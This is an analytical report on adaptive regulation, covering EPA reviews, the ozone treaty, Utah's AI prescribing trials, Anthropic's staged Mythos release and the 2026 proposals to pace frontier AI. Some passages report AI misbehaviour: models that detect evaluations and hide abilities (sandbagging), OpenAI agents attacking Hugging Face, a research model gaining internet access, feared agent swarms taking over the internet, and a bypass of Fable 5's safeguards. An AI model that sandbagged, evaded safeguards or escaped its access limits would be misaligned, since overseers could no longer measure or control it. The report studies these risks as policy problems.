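| On a fixed date | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews its air-quality standards every five years | Utah's waivers for AI companies expire after 12 months unless the state extends them |
| When something happens | Federal investigators examine each American plane crash and recommend safety changes | A carbon market in the north-eastern United States releases extra permits when the price passes a set level |

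Every version of adaptive regulation needs a quantity that someone measures, a trigger that determines when the measurement calls for action, and someone with a duty to act. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, adds that officials should be able to both tighten and loosen a rule. If they can only tighten it, they may regulate more than the risk justifies, and if they can only loosen it, the industry may capture the process.

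Automatic revision is faster than discretionary revision but can handle fewer kinds of problems. A price trigger can release permits without a meeting, but it cannot respond to a problem its designers did not think of. Bennear and Wiener therefore say that the use of automatic revision should depend on whether officials already have enough data to set the thresholds.

American rules on airborne particles show that discretionary revision can change what a rule measures. Regulators first measured all soot and dust together. When studies linked the smaller particles most strongly to illness, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later set limits for those under 2.5. A formula written in the 1970s could not have made that change. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the coming reviews.

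Such programmes are rare. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that committed in advance to reconsider a rule and gathered new evidence to do so. Five of the 32 candidates qualified. In six others, agencies had promised regular reviews, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. The highway safety agency had studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the results to change a rule.

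### What adaptability costs

A company deciding whether to build a factory wants to know which rules will apply in ten years. Officials worry that it is unfair to make a company comply with a rule they may soon relax. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would rather have a poor rule that stays the same than a better one that keeps changing. Reviews also cost money. Expert panels used to update America's recommended daily nutrient intakes about every five years, but after their core funding ended in 1995, they did so only when they could find sponsors.

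Each review also reopens the original dispute, and whoever conducts it comes under pressure from all sides. Consumer and environmental groups may fear that industry will outspend them at every review. All five programmes in the survey dealt with this by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. Congress saw the need for this separation after cargo doors on the DC-10 airliner failed in flight. Critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the crash investigators' recommendations, and in 1975 Congress made the investigators fully independent. They have since issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80 per cent of them.

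The hardest drawback to avoid is dependence on data that the regulated companies control, as with Merck's trials of Vioxx. Requiring reviews also does not ensure that they happen on time. The EPA has often missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) nevertheless recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because officials know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. McCray and colleagues would use it more selectively, where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes are very high. The two positions differ little in practice, since most important new technologies meet at least one of those conditions.

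### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly rise into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, a larger loss than anyone had predicted.

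Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Industrial countries promised to hold their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut them by 20 per cent from 1993 and by half from 1998. They also promised to freeze their production and consumption of halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply.

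Those cuts were too small, but the treaty also included a process for revising them. Members had to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, with the help of expert panels. Three panels now assess the atmosphere, the effects on health and the environment, and the available technology and its costs. The panels report their findings, and governments decide how to respond.

Members can use a procedure called adjustment to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the industrial countries voting. An adjustment binds every member, even those that opposed it, and takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them. No parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an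 amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992.

By the time of that meeting, scientists had linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine and had also found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere. The London adjustments required industrial countries to stop producing CFCs by 2000, apart from a few essential uses. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments changed the deadline to the start of 1996. Developing countries followed in 2010, with help from a fund that richer countries had set up in London. Under the 1987 cuts alone, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising through this century, so revising the treaty did more for the ozone layer than the original limits did.

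### Illicit CFC-11

Governments report their own production of CFCs to the treaty's secretariat, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. For CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, the calculation is roughly:

yearly change in the amount in the air = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ 52)

The gas has an average lifetime of 52 years, so with no emissions the amount would fall by about 1.9 per cent a year. It fell more slowly even under the ban, because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking.

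In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed from about 0.9 per cent a year before 2012 to about 0.4 per cent. Emissions must have risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their pre-2012 level.

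The treaty therefore passed a difficult test, though slowly. Scientists published evidence of the increase about six years after it began, and there were too few monitoring stations to locate the rest of the emissions. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in its 2022 assessment that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is slow because CFCs remain in the air for decades.

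### Why ozone was easier than most problems

A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs were a minor part of its business, and it stood to sell the replacements. The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting CFC trade with those that didn't. Rich countries expected strict limits to prevent so many skin cancers among their own citizens that the limits were worth the cost to them even if other countries did less.

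Substitutes also mattered, but not all of them were ready in 1987. Electronics companies had considered one CFC almost irreplaceable for cleaning circuit boards. Once they knew supplies would end, they switched to water-based cleaners or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. Like California's order for zero-emission cars, the treaty helped to create the technology that made compliance affordable. Some early substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty again in 2016 to reduce their use.

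McCray and colleagues note that other international agreements, including the whaling convention, provide for revision as information changes. Such provisions help only if members want to use them. The ozone treaty's members could agree on stricter limits partly because each round of cuts proved cheaper than industry had feared.

### Utah's legal waiver

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under a temporary exemption from a rule while officials watch the results. Britain's financial regulator made the idea popular when it opened one in 2016. Utah's sandbox covers any use of AI that a state rule prevents, although most of its projects have been in health care.

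Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the sandbox. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs the agreement. Each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by up to a year each time. The main purpose is to gather evidence about whether the legislature or the agency should change the rule for everyone.

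The first medical waiver went to Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed professional. Patients kept their right to sue. Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often reviewing doctors agreed with its decisions. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

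On paper, Utah has answers to all four questions about control. It receives data, sets how quickly human review declines, can stop the trial and can change its terms in writing. Responsibility is less clear. The office says in its published answers that licensing standards still apply in full to the doctors responsible for these systems, but the Doctronic agreement waives several of those standards for a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber.

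### Renewing prescriptions

Doctronic's system checks a patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about their health, and then renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. Doctronic charges $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore. The system can renew nearly 200 medicines, excluding controlled substances, but cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

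Before the trial, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also tested the AI on new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient.

In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the next, doctors check a random sample of about 10 per cent. The agreement originally let the system move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of fewer than two for each drug on the list. The office has since changed the threshold to 250 for each group of drugs, and it must approve each move. It also removed butalbital, a potentially habit-forming sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.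 Adaptive regulation is meant to allow quick corrections like these, which the office made without a new law.

The state described the first results in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update about three months after launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

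These results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because doctors were still authorising every renewal. The company also graded the disagreements itself. The state says it audits key figures, which reduces this problem if the auditors see the underlying cases as well as the totals.

### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the trial. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued in its letter that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend years on outdated treatment. The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), noting that 11 of the board's 14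 members had signed the letter.

The complaint about consultation was well founded, and the state later began showing proposals to a working group from the board. The medical argument depends on how renewals usually work. Doctronic notes in its proposal that doctors often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects may be more careful than the present system. But a patient's own doctor usually has their medical record, which may show a test result or a second illness that the patient does not mention. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to that record a condition of the trial.

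Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to the design of the trials, warning that doctors who check every case at first will end up checking only occasionally, while the AI makes decisions by itself. The plan does work this way, but the state would answer that each reduction in checking depends on evidence. The strength of that answer depends on how much the state can learn from the early cases.

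### The acne trial

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a trial in which an AI prescribes new treatments, which is riskier than renewing existing prescriptions. Adults with mild to moderate acne scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The AI grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The trial excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, and Nolla must tell the state about any adverse event within 24 hours, as Cybernews reports in *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

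For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that they do this weekly, while HealthDay reports that they check at least 10 per cent once a month.

The earlier calculation for rare side effects also shows what can be learned from these numbers. The table assumes that the reviewing doctor recognises every harmful error.

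| True error rate | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

By the rule of 3, if doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. With no errors, the limit is 1.2 per cent for a group of 250 Doctronic renewals and 0.6 per cent for 500 patients. If doctors disagree with the AI over five of the first 100 patients, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from under 2 to about 11 per cent.

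This may be enough for acne creams. The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using a cream. An error rate of 0.6 per cent would be much more worrying for a heart drug. The state says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm, but the Doctronic agreement requires the same 250 renewals for every group of drugs.

The calculation also overstates how well the trial can detect errors, because a reviewing doctor will miss some. The doctor mostly sees the same photographs and answers as the AI, so neither may notice what the patient left out. Creams take weeks to work, so the trial could pass its 100th patient before anyone knows how the first ones fared. Unlike a pill, which stays the same after its trial, the software may be updated, and the earlier cases would then be weaker evidence. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand,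 according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A test that large could reveal quite rare errors, but only if its cases resembled real patients and someone knew the right answers.

Once doctors check only 10 per cent of prescriptions, nine out of ten errors will go unreviewed, though sampling can still show that the overall error rate has risen. If the AI treated 1,000 patients a month, doctors would check 100 of them and would need five months to match the 500 cases of the first two stages.

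Nolla consulted the licensing board before the trial began, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine alone. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that such systems should meet the same high standards as doctors and that he does not think they can. Neither trial directly tests this claim, because neither assigns patients at random to the AI or to a doctor. The closest measure is how often doctors agree with the AI, but two doctors may also disagree about the same patient, and when a doctor and the AI disagree, the AI will sometimes be right.

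Utah has approved more trials. The Office of AI Policy has an agreement on prescription renewals with a second company, Legion Health. August AI plans to renew medicines for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will offer pelvic-floor therapy.

### Laws that tighten automatically

Utah loosens its supervision of an AI system as evidence of safety builds up. Some scholars propose AI laws that would instead tighten, without another vote, once AI passes a stated threshold. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, recommends two devices. A trigger brings a complete rule into force at a set point, such as a ban on certain training data once a model reaches a given benchmark score. A sliding scale raises requirements gradually as models become more capable. Skladany would also tie some laws to AI's effects, so that heavy job losses would automatically increase unemployment benefits.

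Several AI companies have already made promises of this form, known as if-then commitments. A company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will add strong safeguards before releasing it. Skladany considers these promises insufficient because they do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide what is safe enough.

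Automatic laws would have two advantages over scheduled reviews. Legislators could debate the response before a crisis, when no company yet has a product to defend. Developers would also know beforehand what requirements each advance would trigger, which partly answers the complaint that adaptive rules create uncertainty.

The thresholds are hard to choose. Bennear and Wiener's test requires enough data to set them now, and few of Skladany's examples pass it. For example, nobody knows what benchmark score makes it dangerous to train a model on research into human weaknesses. Skladany replies that legislators can always amend the law, but a law that needs frequent amendment brings back the delays that the triggers were supposed to prevent.

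*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a more cautious design for robots in workplaces. In one example, officials would review a warehouse operator if its robots' working hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. The review could lead to advance notice for workers or retraining that the firm helps to pay for. Liu says the numbers are only illustrations. A badly chosen number would do less damage here because the trigger starts a review instead of imposing a ban.

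### Gaming the threshold

Once a number has legal consequences, people have a reason to manage the number instead of the risk behind it. The warehouse operator in Liu's example could avoid the trigger by expanding its robots' hours by 19 per cent a year, or by moving some robots to a subsidiary. After five years of 19 per cent growth, the robots would be working about 2.4 times as many hours. A second trigger based on total growth since the start would catch this, but it would make the rule more complicated.

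Companies can also interfere with the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test, give it too little computing time to show what it can do, or delay the test until after release. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so a model might hide an ability without instruction from its developer.

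Even an honest measurement may be too imprecise for an exact legal threshold. Suppose a law required outside inspection of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours on METR's tests. If the measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, as one reanalysis of earlier METR data suggested, a model that measured exactly 24 hours might have a true horizon anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would trigger the inspection requirement about four months too early or too late. Developers would have good grounds to contest a borderline result in court.

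*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* advises regulators to expect circumvention and political backlash, and to prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it. Liu suggests records that outsiders can audit, independent checks and regular revision of the thresholds. Independent checks helped most in the ozone case, because scientists could measure CFC-11 in the open air regardless of what factories or governments reported. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure an AI model's abilities from outside the company that holds it, so a law with automatic triggers would also have to give them access to the model. Revising the thresholds would bring back discretionary review, with its delays and pressure on the reviewer.

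## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders before the public

In April 2026 Anthropic released a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in stages, though no regulator required it to. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic withheld it from the public and first gave it to organisations that could use it to repair software.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider misuse a program. One had remained for 27 years in an operating system known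 for its security.

Anthropic gave early access to organisations whose software fixes would protect many others, because anyone who used flawed software was at risk whether or not they had access to the model. Early access therefore served a different purpose than it does in a drug trial.

OpenAI had tried another kind of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not take it back. Two graduate students released their own copy of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI did. Anthropic kept more control over Mythos Preview because customers used it on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, but Anthropic could not control how soon a rival would build something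 similar.

### Finding, fixing and exploiting

Anthropic's plan assumed a race between three rates: how fast people find flaws, fix them and exploit them. The first two determine the backlog:

unfixed flaws tomorrow = unfixed flaws today + flaws found − flaws fixed

A backlog of unrepaired flaws does little harm until attackers can also find the flaws and build exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break in. Early access therefore helps only if defenders repair their software before attackers get comparable tools.

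AI speeds up finding software flaws more than fixing them. Anthropic reported on 22 May that the main constraint had become checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. The people who maintain the software took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that the model had found, and users then had to install the patch. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days the year before. One security firm saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. That was a single case, and attackers never use most flaws, but a company that takes six weeks to patch has little protection against an attacker that fast.

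### How capable the model was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, treating finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

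The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic's credits had paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with other AI systems. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

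In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review does not settle the question. But Anthropic's reason for restricting access depends more on the model's ability to exploit flaws, where its lead was clear.

Britain's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. However, Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute's researchers could not tell whether the model could successfully attack well-defended systems.

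### How defenders used the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies that own their code can fix it quickly, but outsiders cannot see most of the partners' repairs.

Anthropic publishes figures for open-source software. The table combines its May update, the May counts quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), and the November dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

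| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of unpatched flaws somewhat overstates the danger, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some of those will be false alarms.

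The security company VulnCheck gave a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, or 0.6 per cent. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that VulnCheck had counted as fixes only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which leaves out many patches. VulnCheck's total also includes thousands of possible flaws that nobody had yet checked or reported. A fairer comparison is 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or 12 per cent. That is still low after seven months, so VulnCheck's complaint about the pace of repair is sound.

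Poor reports made the problem worse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), curl's lead developer assessed 34 later reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Because curl receives so many reports from all sources, since 26 October it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them as soon as the developers can.

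Anthropic originally budgeted far more money for running the model than for helping maintainers. Many partners also use the model to write patches, but someone who knows the software still has to check them. Partners with their own security staff could make good use of the head start, while volunteer maintainers mostly got more work.

### Recorded flaws and actual attacks

Public databases recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities across all software between January and mid-November 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures in wallstreet-online's *Banken, Flughäfen, Geheimdienste*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French site Clubic.

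Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number exploited rises as the total grows. At 1.4 per cent, 100,000 flaws would mean about 1,400 exploited, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025. In August, however, VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. His figures covered the first half of 2026, so both statements could be true if attacks increased after June.

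By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 of the year's recorded flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But exploitation would also be rare if the programme had worked, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

### The PHP leak

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had found the flaws using models from OpenAI and Google. By then, people outside Anthropic's programme could also use AI to find critical flaws.

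Developers usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. By convention, whoever finds the flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to install the patch. Word of the PHP flaws leaked early, so attackers knew where to look before most websites were protected. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

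Defenders can speed up repairs only so far before the repairs themselves cause serious damage. In November, an internal network at the US National Security Agency failed while staff were installing patches. CBS News, cited by wallstreet-online, linked the failure to the PHP fixes. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that this was the only one of several American outages that month with an explicit public link to AI. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase gave other explanations for theirs. Companies delay patches partly to test them, and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024.

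### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's lead over rivals may have lasted only five weeks. On 14 May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI later judged GPT-5.5 clearly weaker at exploitation, and said some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests too easy to separate the two models.

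Access to Anthropic's own models changed several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public can use Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after a US government order |
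| Late June | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regain Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public regains Fable 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

The public release came nine weeks after the announcement. An ordinary round of repairs takes about eight weeks, with two weeks to write a patch and 43 days to install it, so defenders had time for roughly one round and almost no time to work through a backlog.

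Fable 5 had safeguards meant to keep the public from using the hacking skills that Anthropic had withheld. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened for hacking requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the classifiers worked, an attacker using Fable 5 gained little. But a week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell what changed in that week.

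Amazon researchers soon found a way around the safeguards, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The government responded by barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted most of the restrictions after Anthropic blocked the technique in most cases and agreed to let officials test future models before release.

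Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. When such models catch up with Mythos depends on the skill. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised in April, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models similar to Mythos across its full range of abilities within 6 to 12 months, which meant December 2026 at the earliest, and that some might release them without safeguards.

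### Who chose the defenders, and who gained

Anthropic decided which organisations would get protection first, and its decision affected billions of people who had no say in it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Anthropic had discussed the model with American officials, and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. It could also argue that waiting for such a body would have used up the defenders' head start.

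With the June order, the government took over the decision, but its process was no better. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no specific reasons, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and transparent procedures, but no such procedures existed in June.

Critics can also object that the chosen companies gained an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the model through their cloud services. JPMorganChase had early access, while German banks were asking authorities and experts about the risks, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The best reply is that repairing shared software protects everyone who uses it. This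 is a good reason to include Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker reason to include a single bank, whose repairs mainly protect itself and its customers.

The publicity helped Anthropic too. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and criticised the company for asking people to trust figures they could not check. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The warning could still be accurate, and Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype.

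Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust. The company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from a flaw's details, for each open-source flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. A hash does not prove that a flaw was serious, and the ledger does not cover flaws that partners found in their own products.

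## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

By releasing Mythos Preview in stages, Anthropic controlled who could use a finished model, but not how soon it or a rival would build a stronger one. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies proposed what they called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without necessarily halting progress.

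### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. A week later, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

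Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause some of its training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

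On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a general slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

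Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the second step would need an exemption from the US government, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei compared one potential global agreement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought it was only just possible.

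Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too, while Musk's reply, "Dario is right", contained no commitment (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Altman later wrote that pacing did not mean stopping.

President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Alberto quotes both replies in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. So neither government had accepted the step that depended on it.

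Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He set out principles for a US law and announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough by January (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)).

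On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, notes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders worry more about how much smarter than people it should become.

### How the rules would work

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four ways to slow AI. The table lists the four proposals along with Amodei's waiting periods and OpenAI's thresholds.

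| Rule | Suggested level | What an inspector would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All computing power serves customers | Whether any computers are training a frontier model |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What each group of computers is doing, and for whom |
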